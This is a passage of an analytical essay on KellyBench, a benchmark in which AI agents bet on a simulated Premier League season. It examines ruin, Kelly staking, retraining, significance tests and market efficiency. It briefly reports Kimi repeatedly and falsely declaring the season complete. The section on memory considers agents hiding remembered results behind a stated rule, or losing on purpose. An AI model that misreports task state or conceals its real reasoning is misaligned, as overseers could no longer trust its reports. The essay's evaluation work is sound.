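The inferred values also suggest which runs General Reasoning added after the first release. GPT-5.4's three unreported runs average −13.6%, exactly its mean in that release. Opus's three middle runs average −11%, which matches the first-release figure in El Cronista's Spanish-language news report, *Los modelos de IA pierden hasta la camisa apostando*. If these are the original runs, the two added for each model were its best and its worst, and the first three had made both models look much more consistent than they were.

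The change was more serious for Gemini. El Cronista reports that one of Gemini's three original runs made a 34% profit and another went bankrupt. If the revised results include those three runs, both of the added runs went bankrupt, and the share of bankrupt runs rose from one in three to three in five. Five runs still give only a rough idea of how often a model goes bankrupt.

### Why an average return can hide ruin

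A return can't fall below −100% but has no upper limit, so one large win can offset several bankruptcies in an average. A model that went bankrupt in four runs and turned £220 into £1,100 in a fifth would have a mean return of zero, higher than that of any model in the table. The extreme case is Kelly's gambler who stakes everything on every bet, who has the highest expected bankroll but is almost certain to be ruined.

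Mean log growth treats ruin very differently. A single ruined run makes the average minus infinity, however well the other runs did.

Mean log growth is useless for comparing models with ruined runs. GLM-5 had one ruined run and Gemini had three, but both have the same score. Leaving out the ruined runs would be misleading because it would remove those models' worst results.

Replacing zero with a small amount doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the amount chosen. If GLM-5's bankrupt run had finished with a penny, the model's mean log growth would have been about −2.4. With a tenth of a penny, it would have been about −2.9. In either case, the mean return would differ from its actual value by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

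The same issue affects the reward agents receive during a run. Grady and colleagues don't say what reward the simulation gives when the bankroll reaches zero. Anyone training a model on this reward would have to choose a finite penalty for ruin, and that choice would influence how strongly the model learned to avoid it.

The median return is a useful addition because a single extreme run can't dominate it. Gemini's median is −100% and Kimi's is about −89%, which reverses their order by mean return. A typical Gemini run lost everything, but one profitable run raised the model's average. Grady and colleagues report the mean return together with the number of ruined runs, which also shows this.

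### Strategy scores and ruin

Runs with more sophisticated strategies ended in ruin less often. On Grady and colleagues' 52-point scale for judging strategies, about 8% of the runs that scored 11 to 18 points ended in ruin, compared with about 55% of those that scored 0 to 5. A link this strong would be very unlikely to appear by chance if score and ruin were unrelated (p < 0.001).

Part of this link is built into the scale, because the scale rewards fractional Kelly staking, which makes ruin much less likely if the agent sticks to it. Grady and colleagues say this probably explains the strength of the result. The score therefore can't show whether better forecasting methods also protect an agent from ruin.

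The groups are also small. A rate of 55% could mean 5 runs out of 9 or 6 out of 11, and 8% could mean 1 out of 12. If there were 12 high-scoring runs, one more bankruptcy would double their rate to 17%.

Differences between the models could account for much of the pattern too. The calculated averages were 4.6 points for Gemini, which had half of the bankruptcies, and 11.6 and 13.8 points for GPT-5.4 and Opus, which had none. These models differ in many ways besides the sophistication of their strategies, including how reliably they operate the software. Runs of the same model are also likely to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated runs, and the test may overstate how certain the link is.

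Ruin may also lower the score, because an agent that goes bankrupt early has fewer matchdays to retrain its model or improve its strategy, and so fewer chances to earn points. A fairer comparison would score every agent's strategy before its first bet and then count how many went bankrupt.

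## Updating the model and the stakes during the season

An agent that stays solvent gets new results about 120 times in a season, and it can respond in three ways. It can retrain the same model with the latest matches, which helps when teams have changed since the last fit. It can replace the model, which helps when the method itself is faulty. Or it can keep the forecasts and change how much it stakes on them. Smaller stakes help when it is unclear how reliable the forecasts are.

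Grady and colleagues found that most agents did little to update their betting models or stakes during the season. They saw changes of strategy only in the strongest agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### Retraining

A matchday adds about three matches to a training set of thousands. If a model starts with ten seasons of data, or 3,800 matches, another full season makes up only 9% of the enlarged set. Retraining therefore changes the forecasts noticeably only if the model gives recent matches extra weight.

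Updating the model's inputs can matter more than refitting it. A model that the agent never refits still responds to new results if the agent recalculates recent form or Elo ratings before each matchday. The Kimi K2.5 run that found a 233% edge on Sheffield United froze both the model and the historical statistics it used.

Three GPT-5.4 runs retrained their models on new data. A GLM-5 run refitted its random forest after every matchday, and its bankroll more than doubled to £464 on longshot wins. It then kept backing underdogs and, despite the refitting, lost all its gains in the last fifteen matchdays and finished at £155.

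The published figures for how many runs retrained are inconsistent. Grady and colleagues write that the majority fitted a model once and never updated it, but their table of failures lists only 7 of 25 runs as never retraining. The appendix supports the text. It describes at least eight runs that seem never to have retrained (four by Gemini 3.1 Pro, three by Opus and one by Kimi) and exactly seven that did retrain or adapt (three by GPT-5.4, two by Opus, and one each by GLM-5 and Gemini). The table may therefore mistakenly give the number of runs that did retrain.

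### Replacing the model

The agent in the Opus run that lost £28 on the opening day made the most thorough change. It concluded that its forecasts relied mostly on how often home teams win in general. It replaced its original model, which combined many small decision trees, with one that predicts how many goals each team will score and then moves the result towards the bookmaker's odds. The bankroll fell as low as £135 but finished at £219, almost exactly where it began.

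Grady and colleagues call this the most impressive self-correction in the benchmark. The diagnosis was sound, though the model's implausible forecast for Burnley could have prompted it before kick-off. The recovery is less convincing as evidence that the new model was good. The 62% rise is measured from the lowest point of the season, which nobody could identify until afterwards. By calculation, a bettor who knows no more than the market and places 200 bets of 4% each at odds of 1.9 has roughly a one-in-ten chance of finishing at least 62% above the season's low. Grady and colleagues also don't say when the agent switched models, so some of the fall to £135 may have happened under the new one.

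There is a theoretical reason to start from the odds. Despons, Peliti and Lacoste (2022), in *Adaptive Strategies in Kelly's Horse Races Model*, studied a gambler who bets on the same horses again and again without knowing their chances. The gambler begins by treating all *M* horses as equally likely to win. After *t* races, of which a horse has won *n*, the gambler stakes the share (*n* + 1)/(*t* + *M*) of the bankroll on that horse. The bankroll shrinks while the gambler is learning and reaches its lowest point after about

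*t** = (*M* − 1) / (2*D*)

races, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the odds from the true chances. With three outcomes, this is 1/*D*. If *D* is 0.01, the learning phase lasts about 100 races, and if it is 0.002, it lasts about 500, which is more than the number of matches in a Premier League season. If the odds are exactly right, the bankroll never recovers.

Starting from the bookmaker's probabilities instead of equal chances reduced the early losses. Football is more complicated than this model, because every match has different probabilities and the bookmaker takes a margin. But KellyBench agents had decades of past results to learn from before they placed any bets.

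In *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020), models that used the odds as an input were consistently more accurate than models that did not. But a forecast that is close to the bookmaker's leaves little to bet on, so the researchers trained their models to give up some accuracy for independence from the bookmaker. By moving towards the odds, Opus's new model would have found fewer false edges than the old one, but probably fewer real ones too.

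### Changing the stakes

Another Opus run kept betting but cut its stakes from 0.25 to 0.15 of the Kelly amount after a series of losses. Morse showed that fractional Kelly amounts to averaging the model's probability with the one implied by the odds, so this cut was equivalent to lowering the model's weight from 25% to 15%.

The agent should lower its Kelly fraction after losses only if the losses are evidence that its model overestimates its edges. A smaller bankroll is not in itself a reason to lower it, because Kelly stakes are a share of the current bankroll and so already fall in pounds as the money runs down.

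Large losses at quarter Kelly are good evidence that the forecasts are wrong. Under Thorp's approximation, a quarter Kelly bettor whose probabilities are right has about an 8% chance of ever falling to 70% of the starting bankroll. The chance of falling from £220 to £135, as the run with the rebuilt model did, is about 3%. Such a loss could be bad luck, but an agent in that position should strongly suspect its forecasts.

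The cut may have had little effect, because many of Opus's stakes were at a minimum of £2 to £5. With a bankroll of £150 and a Kelly stake of 8%, for example, the calculated stake falls from £3 to £1.80, but a £5 minimum would raise either to £5. Grady and colleagues don't report how this run finished. If it was one of the two Opus runs they describe as adapting, it lost between 13.8% and 44.7%.

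An agent can also adjust its stakes too much in response to recent results. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) illustrates a scheme that estimates the chance of winning from the most recent bets and recalculates the Kelly stake each time. In its example, the bettor has a 60% chance of winning each coin toss at even money, so the correct stake is 20% of the bankroll. If the bettor uses the last 25 tosses, the calculated stake has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so it will often be near zero or 40% even though the coin never changes.

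### How many bets it takes to detect an edge

Profits and losses are a poor guide to whether a strategy works, because luck dominates them for a long time. A £1 bet at even money wins or loses £1, so the standard deviation of its profit is about £1. Over *n* such bets, the standard deviation of the average profit is 1/√*n*. For an edge of 5p per pound to stand two standard deviations above zero,

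0.05 = 2/√*n*,

which gives *n* = 1,600. Opus averaged 202 bets per run, so it would need about eight seasons.

After 1,600 bets, a bettor with a true 5% edge has only a 50% chance of passing the two-standard-deviation mark, and an 80% chance takes about 3,200 bets. After 202 bets, this bettor would still have a 24% chance of being behind, and a bettor with an edge of −5% would have the same chance of being ahead.

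At longer odds, it takes many more bets to detect an edge, because most of the profit comes from a few wins. The table gives the calculated number of equal bets needed for the edge to be two standard deviations above zero.

| Decimal odds | Bets needed for a 5% edge | Bets needed for a 10% edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 470 | 100 |
| 2.0 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 5.0 | 6,600 | 1,700 |
| 10.0 | 15,000 | 3,900 |

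In one run, Opus's backtest showed a 15.4% return from betting on draws with an apparent edge above 20%. Opus placed only ten such bets during the season, but confirming a 15.4% edge at odds of 4.0 would take about 550 bets.

Real bettors face the same difficulty. In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) looked for football odds that were unusually generous compared with the average across bookmakers. They made 672 bets of $50, some on paper and some with real money, and earned a return of 6.2%. Random betting would have done at least as well about one time in 11. Their simulation on ten years of closing odds returned only 3.5%, but it covered 56,435 bets, and random betting had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of matching that return.

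### Log loss as a faster signal

An agent can learn more quickly by scoring its forecasts. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue that profit depends on timing, stake size and appetite for risk as well as forecasting skill. They instead score AI agents' probabilities using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result.

By one calculation, detecting an advantage of 0.02 over the market with an 80% chance of success takes about 350 forecasts, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. These are large advantages for football. A perfect forecaster would lead by 0.02 only if the market's probabilities were typically wrong by about 14 percentage points.

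Log loss seems to be a better choice than the Brier score for this purpose. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, used odds from 39,343 matches to simulate pairs of forecasters, one of whom always gave the true probabilities. With the same number of matches, log loss identified that forecaster more often than two other scores did, and its advantage was clearest when the forecasts were similar.

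Log loss is especially useful for exposing a bad model because it rises with the size of the model's errors. If the market's probabilities are right, average profit per pound doesn't measure the size of those errors, because every bet loses about 5p per pound on average whether the agent's model is wrong by 3 percentage points or by 30.

If the market is right and the model's disagreements with it are moderate, a log loss gap of *D* per match has a variance of about 2*D* per match, and it takes about 8/*D* matches to reach two standard deviations above zero. The gap of 0.080 on Kimi's bets would reach that threshold after about 100 matches, and GLM-5's gap of 0.054 after about 150. Using profits to detect a loss of 5p per pound staked would take about 1,600 bets at even money.

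GPT-5.4 and Opus had gaps of only 0.016, which would take about 500 bets to detect. A small, constant edge at even money shows up no faster in log loss than in profit, because both depend only on the number of wins. The advantage of log loss is then that it can use more data. An agent can score its forecasts for every match, including those it didn't bet on, and for past matches it kept out of training. KellyBench's historical odds cover 21 full seasons, or nearly 8,000 matches, although the oldest may have little relevance to current teams.

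A model that scores slightly worse than the market overall can still produce profitable bets, because it may be more accurate than the market on certain kinds of match.

### Switching between four rules

An agent can adapt constantly and still do badly. In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent tracked the cumulative returns of four betting rules and always used the one with the highest return so far. Grady and colleagues consider this the most sophisticated strategy of any GPT-5.4 run, but it lost 32.9%, the model's worst result.

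Past returns are a weak basis for choosing among rules. Suppose all four rules are equally good and each has made 25 even-money bets on different matches. The leader will appear to earn about 21p more per pound staked than it really does. If one rule really earns 5p more per pound than the others, it will lead after 100 bets each only about 40% of the time, while a random choice would pick it 25% of the time.

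The leading rule is also likely to be a risky one, because a rule that backs longshots has more variable results and so is more likely to be far ahead by luck. An agent that switches to it and keeps staking a flat share of its bankroll takes on more risk just after a lucky streak. The agent could have reduced this risk by comparing the rules' forecasts as well as their profits, or by requiring a large lead before it switched.

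With so few bets, the same strategy could have made a profit in another season, so one bad run doesn't prove that switching caused the loss.

### Was penny betting good risk management?

Another GPT-5.4 agent nearly stopped betting because it had only weak evidence of an edge. It used about 160 tool calls to build its model before placing its first bet. It later found that the model's log loss was 0.974, slightly worse than the 0.971 for the market's closing odds, and it placed penny bets on 60% of the season's matchdays.

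The difference of 0.003 is too small to show that the market was the better forecaster. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) treats forecasters as Kelly bettors who bet against each other, and shows that each one's share of the money matches the probability, by Bayes' theorem, that its model is the correct one. If the agent's model and the market start with equal shares, a gap of 0.003 over 380 matches leaves the model with a calculated 24% of the money, which favours the market by only about three to one.

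The agent did not need to settle that question. It could make money only by beating the market by enough to cover the bookmaker's margin, and nothing in its results suggested that it could. Without an edge, the Kelly stake is zero, and the closest stake the rules allowed was a penny.

Penny bets on 72 matchdays could cost at most 72p. If GPT-5.4 had instead bet its usual 4% to 8% once per matchday, with no information beyond the market odds, it would have lost a calculated 13% to 25% of the bankroll on average.

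Betting pennies was one of the best staking decisions in the benchmark, but it left the agent unable to make a meaningful profit. Grady and colleagues describe it as preserving capital while giving up any upside. They say the agent kept to penny bets for the rest of the season, which suggests that it had stopped looking for an edge or never found one.

An agent making penny bets can keep looking for a better model. Despons and colleagues advise their gambler to watch without betting until the learning phase is over, and a KellyBench agent could do almost the same. It could try new models, record the bets they recommended, and return to larger stakes if one of them beat the market on matches it had not trained on. It could also test whether a blend of its model and the odds had a lower log loss than the odds alone. If so, the model contained some information that the market lacked, even though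 the model was slightly worse overall.

The agent might also have switched sooner, since it could have made a similar comparison on past seasons before the first bet. Grady and colleagues don't say which matches the two log losses come from, but they attribute the decision to switch to results during the season.

### Diagnoses that changed nothing

GLM-5 wrote more about its own mistakes than any other model did, and often proposed fixes, but it rarely carried them out. In its best run, it criticized its poor forecasts for promoted teams, among other problems, but never corrected its forecasting model in response.

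The agent could easily have replaced its fixed 25% chance of a draw. Its software already included a Poisson model, which gives a probability for every number of goals a team might score. Adding up the probabilities of 0–0, 1–1, 2–2 and so on gives the chance of a draw, which works out to 26% if both teams are expected to score 1.3 goals, and 14% if one is expected to score 2.5 and the other 0.6.

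The evidence that the model overestimated home advantage was less clear. The agent had noticed that the model forecast home wins in 40% of matches, but home teams won only about 30%. A gap of that size takes about 96 matches to reach two standard deviations, and Grady and colleagues don't report how many the agent had counted. The agent could have checked the finding against past seasons before changing the model.

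The agent's only change was to raise its minimum edge for placing a bet. This reduces the number of bets but not the errors in the forecasts, so the later recovery may have been partly luck.

### Declaring the season over

In 8 of the 25 runs, the agent stopped responding to results because it believed, or at least wrote, that the season had ended. In the most extreme case, Kimi declared the season complete 39 times while its bankroll fell from £220 to £40. This was also the run with the frozen statistics, so Kimi kept summarizing its strategy without ever revising it.

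In another run, Kimi wrote six final summaries, at bankrolls of about £149, £84, £66, £59, £59 and £35, although the simulation gave it the date of the next matchday after each one settled. Grady and colleagues say the agent then went eighteen matchdays without betting before it resumed with stakes of a tenth of a penny. The rules require a bet on every matchday, so it probably placed token bets that they don't mention. The bankroll also rose from about £35 at the last summary to about £49 at the end of the run, which bets of a tenth of a penny cannot explain.

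The pause cost the agent almost nothing, and with Kimi's forecasts it was probably better than betting normally. But the agent paused because it had lost track of the task, whereas the GPT-5.4 agent had decided to protect its money.

### Did adapting improve the results?

Grady and colleagues report that fully adaptive runs lost 11.1% on average, partly adaptive runs 49.6%, and fully static runs 70.0%. They don't list the runs in each group, but only group sizes of 6, 13 and 6 runs fit the published averages.

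Most of this difference could come from which models adapted. Suppose the six fully adaptive runs were the three by GPT-5.4, the two by Opus and the one by GLM-5 that the appendix describes. If each had matched its model's average return, the group would have lost about 16%, compared with an average loss of 45% across all 25 runs. With Gemini's retrained run in place of GLM-5's, the group would have lost about 19%.

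Comparing runs of the same model removes that problem, but leaves very few runs.

| Model | Runs that retrained or adapted | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.3%, and one of −13.8%, −19% or −44.7% | +21.5%, and the remaining two |
| GLM-5 | −29.7% | Mean of −57%, best −14.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +33.7% | Mean of −91% |

GPT-5.4 is missing because the returns of its three retrained runs are not all public.

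The Opus runs don't show whether adapting during the season helped. The two adaptive runs did between 7 points better and 19 points worse on average than the other three, depending on which run was the second adaptive one. Opus's most profitable run never adapted. GLM-5's retrained run beat the average of its other runs but not the best of them, which kept the same model all season.

Gemini is the strongest case for retraining, and Grady and colleagues present it that way. But its retrained run also had a coding error that capped every stake at £10, while three of Gemini's other four runs went bankrupt with reckless or badly designed staking. Retraining may have improved the run's forecasts, but it can't explain why the other runs staked so much.

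Losses may also explain why some agents don't adapt, since an agent that goes bankrupt in the autumn has no chance to adapt in the spring. An agent that can't operate its tools will struggle both to retrain a model and to bet sensibly. To isolate the effect of retraining, researchers would need to compare the retrained model's log loss with that of a frozen copy on the same matches. Grady and colleagues don't report this comparison.

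## What the returns can and cannot show

An agent can lose money in KellyBench because it forecasts badly, because it stakes badly or because it is unlucky. The odds may also be too accurate for anyone to beat with the data provided. The losses are evidence of bad staking only to the extent that bad forecasts, bad luck and accurate odds don't explain them.

### What the bookmaker's margin costs

A bettor who knows no more than the market loses about 5p per pound staked. If this bettor places 115 bets, GPT-5.4's average, and stakes 5% of the current bankroll on each, the expected final bankroll is

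£220 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.05)^115 = £165,

which is a loss of 25%. The table repeats this calculation for the other models and compares it with what they lost.

| Model | Mean number of bets | Expected loss with 5% stakes and no edge | Actual mean loss | Average stake at which the margin alone would cost that much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 115 | 25% | 7.9% | £3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 202 | 40% | 11.2% | £2.40 |
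| GLM-5 | 221 | 42% | 51.6% | £10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 | 59% | 66.0% | £8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 178 | 36% | 89.6% | £22 |

The figures in the last column are calculated from the loss. If the market's probabilities are right, the expected loss is about 5% of the total amount staked, whatever rule sets the stakes. GPT-5.4's mean loss of about £17 would then imply a total stake of roughly £350, or £3 on each of 115 bets.

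GPT-5.4 usually staked 4% to 8% of its bankroll, or £9 to £18 at the start of the season, so it lost less than a bettor with no edge would expect to lose with those stakes. Its run of penny bets explains part of the difference, and the winning bet at odds of 10.0 in its best run explains much of the rest. Opus often staked its minimum of £2 to £5, so its loss is also no larger than the margin would explain.

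GLM-5 staked 5% of its bankroll in some runs, or £11 at the start, and Gemini staked £10 on every bet in one run. The bookmaker's margin could explain most of these two models' losses without any bad luck.

Kimi's loss is too large for that explanation. Its average stake would have had to be £22, a tenth of its starting bankroll, even though at least two of its runs spent long periods with far less than £220. A few very large bets caused much of the loss. In one of the five runs, Kimi lost an accidental £251 bet on Burnley against Luton, which accounts for £50 of its mean loss of £197. The margin on a bet of that size costs only about £13 on average, but the agent had staked nearly all its money on one result.

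These figures assume that the bookmaker takes the same margin on every kind of bet. According to *Integrity at Stake* (2026), a paper on detecting suspicious betting, several studies of European football have found that longshots are worse value than favourites, but others have found the reverse. If longshots were worse value in KellyBench, the agents that preferred them lost more than 5p per pound.

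### Forecasts or stakes

Grady and colleagues conclude that the models lost money mainly because their forecasts were worse than the market's, and that poor risk management often added to the losses. The log loss gaps support the first conclusion, since no model's forecasts were better than those implied by the odds on the bets it placed.

A bad forecast loses money only if the agent bets on it. Agents that kept their forecasts but bet a penny each matchday would have lost about 0.5% at most. Agents that followed the Kelly rule with the market's probabilities would have found no edge, so they would also have bet pennies. Either change alone would have prevented nearly all of the loss, so there is no neat way to divide it between forecasting and bet sizing.

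Staking was clearly at fault where an agent's bets would have been bad decisions even if its forecasts had been perfect. One Gemini agent accepted bets on which its model predicted a loss, and one Kimi agent ignored its Kelly calculation and staked everything. Opus's opening bet on Burnley is harder to classify, because the stake followed correctly from the forecast. The agent's mistake was trusting a forecast so far from the odds, a failure of both forecasting and risk management.

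A profit is also weak evidence of forecasting accuracy. *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?* (Wunderlich and Memmert, 2020) uses theory, a simulation and data from three sports to show that bettors can make money even if their model is no more accurate than the market. This can happen systematically as well as by luck.

*Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) links accuracy and profit more closely, but for bookmakers. At fair odds, the gap between two bookmakers' log losses determines the ratio of their payouts. A bookmaker whose log loss was 0.080 above the market's, as Kimi's was, would therefore typically pay winners about 8% more than one that used the market's probabilities. Unlike a bookmaker, who has to offer odds on every outcome, a bettor can pick a few, so the three profitable KellyBench runs could have come from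 forecasts that were worse than the market's overall.

### Human bettors and simple rules

To find out whether the season was beatable, Grady and colleagues compared the agents with two simple strategies and two people, who each had a week to build a model. One person was the football modeller who kept fewer than 10 of about 260 variables. The other was an AI researcher with five years' experience in deep learning and none in sports betting.

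| Strategy | Return | Number of bets |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced football modeller | +5.1% | 39 |
| AI researcher | −4.3% | 140 |
| GPT-5.4, mean of five runs | −7.9% | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, mean of five runs | −11.2% | 202 |
| Dixon–Coles model | −15.4% | 249 |

Both people did better than every model's average. But each played the season only once, and the models' individual runs varied widely. Three of the 25 runs made more than the experienced modeller, and at least one other, an Opus run that returned −0.3%, did better than the AI researcher.

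The modeller's profit is weak evidence of an edge. By the modeller's own probabilities, the 39 bets had a 62% chance of making a profit overall. A bettor with no edge who placed 39 equal bets at odds of 1.9 would make a profit about 37% of the time. A profit is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely if the modeller's probabilities were right as it is if the modeller had no edge.

The modeller described the task as hard and the bookmaker's margin as "very unforgiving". Most of the available data were public headline statistics, which left only small edges to find. With more time, the modeller would have built more variables from data on individual players.

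The comparison most clearly shows that betting less often limits the losses from being wrong. The modeller placed 39 bets, about a third as many as GPT-5.4 and about a ninth as many as Gemini. If each bet staked 5% of the bankroll and had no edge, the 39 bets would lose only 9% of the bankroll on average.

The favourites-only strategy always staked 5% of the bankroll on the favourite. It would be a useful comparison because it involves no forecasting, but Grady and colleagues don't give its return in their text or table. With no edge, its expected loss would be 61% if it bet on all 380 matches, or 26% if it bet once per matchday.

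### The Dixon–Coles model

The Dixon–Coles model dates from 1997 and is a standard starting point for predicting football scores. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, describes how it works. Every club has one rating for attack and one for defence, and the model turns these into expected goals:

home side's expected goals = exp(home advantage + home attack − away defence)

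away side's expected goals = exp(away attack − home defence).

A Poisson model then turns the expected goals into chances of a home win, a draw and an away win.

A plain Poisson model treats the two sides' goals as independent, which fits low scores poorly. The Dixon–Coles model therefore adjusts the probabilities of 0–0, 1–0, 0–1 and 1–1. For example, with expected goals of 1.5 and 1.1, a typical adjustment raises the chance of a draw from 26% to 28%.

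The model also gives recent matches more weight. Pitcan's version uses matches from Serie A, Italy's top division, and halves a match's weight after 347 days.

Grady and colleagues write twice that Dixon–Coles beat three of the five AI models, but later that it outperformed all of them. The first statement is correct. Dixon–Coles lost 15.4%, which was less than GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi lost but more than GPT-5.4 and Opus did.

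The decades-old Dixon–Coles method beat three leading AI models, but the result doesn't show whether its forecasts or its stakes made the difference. Grady and colleagues don't report how the Dixon–Coles strategy sized its bets. With no edge, 249 bets would lose 15.4% on average if the mean stake was about £2.70, so the strategy may have done better than GLM-5 or Gemini mainly by staking less.

### One season and one set of fixtures

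Luck has a large effect over a single season. By calculation, a bettor with no edge who places 115 even-money bets of 5% each would finish between −62% and +11% about two-thirds of the time and make a profit about one time in five. GPT-5.4 and Opus each made a profit in one run out of five.

Grady and colleagues tested whether the differences between models were larger than chance would produce. They pooled the log growth from every matchday across each model's five runs, then compared the models in pairs using the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the values from two groups and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They corrected the results for the ten comparisons.

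Five of the ten pairs of models differed significantly at the 5% level. Opus did better than Gemini, GLM-5 and Kimi, and GPT-5.4 did better than Gemini and Kimi. The difference between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 was just short of significance (p = 0.057). The top two models did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did any of the bottom three.

Grady and colleagues warn that the test may overstate significance because every run uses the same fixtures. If the agents in five runs back the same underdog and it wins, they all profit from one piece of luck, but the test counts five separate successes.

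The test also ignores the size of gains and losses, which matters more for judging risk. Suppose one agent gains 1% on nine matchdays out of ten and loses half its money on the tenth, while another breaks even every day. The first agent ranks higher on nine days out of ten, although it is heading for ruin. Penny bets produce growth close to zero, which ranks above every losing day and below every winning one, however small the win.

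A better test would take the difference between two models' growth on each matchday and resample the matchdays to see how much the average difference varies. Pitcan used this approach to compare forecasts, scoring both on the same matches so that unusual results affected them equally. In KellyBench, this test would reduce the problem of shared fixtures, but ruined runs would still need separate treatment because their log growth is minus infinity.

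Grady and colleagues also estimated how Opus's season might have gone with different luck. They picked one of its five runs at random, built a new season by drawing matchdays at random from that run, and repeated the process 50,000 times. About 33% of the simulated seasons made a profit.

A bettor with no edge could also finish ahead about a third of the time. After 202 equal bets, the average number Opus placed, the calculated chance of being ahead is 24% at even money and about 35% at odds of 5.0. The resampling therefore gives no sign that Opus had an edge, but it also doesn't show that Opus was worse than a bettor who knew as much as the market.

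Resampling cannot remove the peculiarities of the 2023–24 season, because every simulated season reuses its matches. Matches averaged 3.28 goals, compared with a historical average of 2.67, and there were 15 fewer draws than usual. Agents that backed draws or low scores would all have done worse as a result, in both the real season and the simulated ones.

Some of this was bad luck and some was a change the agents could have noticed. By calculation, the number of draws was about 1.8 standard deviations below average, which could easily happen by chance. The rise in goals was about seven standard deviations, too large to be chance. If scoring was at its new level from the start, the change would have been clear after roughly 30 matches. An agent could have used it to correct its forecasts, but would have made money from it only if the bookmakers had been slower to adjust.

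More seasons would help separate skill from luck. KellyBench already includes 2000–01, 2010–11 and 2020–21, which General Reasoning set aside for training agents. Running five models five times on each season would add 75 runs and cost about $150,000 if each run cost as much as a GPT-5.4 run.

### Did the set-up hold the models back?

The agents might have done better with more guidance or different software. Grady and colleagues scored each run's strategy on a 52-point rubric with 45 criteria, which is one guide to how well the agents used what they had. An agent earns two points for modelling changes in team strength with a state-space model, which treats strength as a hidden quantity that shifts over time, and one point for a simpler method such as Elo ratings. It also earns a point for treating promoted teams separately and another for allowing that a promising result may be a fluke.

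| Strategy | Mean rubric score | Mean number of tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced football modeller | 73.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% | 564 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% | 848 |
| GLM-5 | 17.3% | 753 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.7% | 636 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 734 |

The low scores support the view that the agents left useful options untried. Nearly all of them ignored the detailed data on individual players and built their models from team statistics. Making more tool calls didn't bring higher scores, since Opus scored highest with the fewest.

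Runs that scored higher on the rubric tended to have better returns, but that doesn't prove that sophistication improves returns, because the rubric also rewards cautious staking. Grady and colleagues have published only four of the criteria, to keep the test useful for longer, so outsiders can't check how much weight the rubric gives to forecasting and to staking.

The researchers also ran three trials with Opus, each with three runs. In the first, the agent had a research report and more than 30 academic papers on betting and football prediction. In the second, it worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, apparently with the same reading material. Average final bankrolls were lower in these two trials than in the main results.

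The agents read the report but not all of the papers. This material mainly led them to use Dixon–Coles models more often. In three-run comparisons, the rubric score was 29.5% both with and without the papers. Grady and colleagues consider Dixon–Coles outdated and suggest that the agents are poor at judging which research matters.

In the third trial, the agents could read the rubric itself. Their score rose to 55.0% and their mean return to −0.7%, although they didn't follow all of the rubric's advice.

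None of these trials was large enough to detect a moderate effect. The returns of Opus's five main runs have a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, which implies a standard error of about 18 points for the difference between a three-run average and a five-run average. Only a difference of 35 points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance, and the rubric trial's improvement was 10.5 points.

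Even if that improvement is real, better forecasts may not have caused it. An agent that reads advice to use fractional Kelly and to distrust lucky results may bet less and so lose less. Grady and colleagues don't report the log losses and total stakes from these runs, which would settle the question. The trial does suggest that some of Opus's poor choices were habits it could change when told what to do.

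Other set-ups remain untested. Grady and colleagues suggest that a team of agents might do better, with separate agents for building variables, testing strategies and placing bets.

The bookmaker's margin may matter more than any of these changes. With a 2% margin, the lowest available, the bettor with no edge who places 115 bets of 5% would lose 11% on average instead of 25%. Grady and colleagues argue that their choice of a 5.3% margin doesn't invalidate the results because the models typically lost more than 10%. This argument is weaker for GPT-5.4, which lost 7.9%. If its average stake was £5, which is below its usual range, a 2% margin would have added about 8 percentage points to its return, so it would have roughly broken even.

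### Memory of the real results

The models may have remembered how the season went. Grady and colleagues distinguish remembering a match result from remembering the outline of a season, such as Leicester City's surprise title in 2015–16. Either kind of memory could help a bettor.

An agent could hide this knowledge behind a rule. If it remembered that Manchester City had beaten Burnley, it could choose a model that favoured City and say it was following the model. Grady and colleagues would expect such an agent to keep changing its rules to suit the next results, and they saw no sign of this.

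The influence of remembered results would be harder to spot if it affected only a single choice before the season. Football models often raise the chance of a draw to fit past results, as Dixon–Coles does. An agent that remembered how few draws there were in 2023–24 could leave out that adjustment without giving the real reason.

Grady and colleagues doubt that the agents did anything so subtle, mainly because they lost money and used simple strategies. This argument is reasonable for the losing runs, because knowing the results should have helped any agent that wasn't losing on purpose, so memory can't explain the losses. The argument is weaker for the three profitable runs, where remembered results could have contributed to the profit without leaving a trace. The two human bettors could have remembered the season too, which the paper doesn't discuss. Grady and colleagues plan to move to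 live matches, whose results no one can know in advance, once models begin to perform well.

### Can anyone beat these odds?

The Premier League betting market has a reputation as one of the most efficient in the world, meaning its odds already reflect nearly all available information. The agents also lacked some information professional bettors use, such as data on players' movements and detailed records of corners and free kicks.

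Evidence from other matches suggests that closing odds are very hard to improve on. Kaunitz and colleagues found that average closing odds closely matched the frequency of results across 479,440 matches. *Integrity at Stake* concludes that the inefficiencies researchers have found in pre-match odds are neither persistent nor consistent across leagues.

Pitcan tested whether a model could add anything to closing odds. Across 2,660 Serie A matches in seven seasons, a Dixon–Coles model had a log loss of 0.986, against 0.962 for the market, and the market's forecasts were better in every season. Pitcan then blended the two forecasts, much as Benter did for horse races. The best weight for the model was zero, and the blend got steadily worse as the weight increased.

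Goals are rare and partly a matter of luck, so Pitcan also built a model from shots on target. This model contained information the goals model lacked, but its best weight when combined with the market was again zero.

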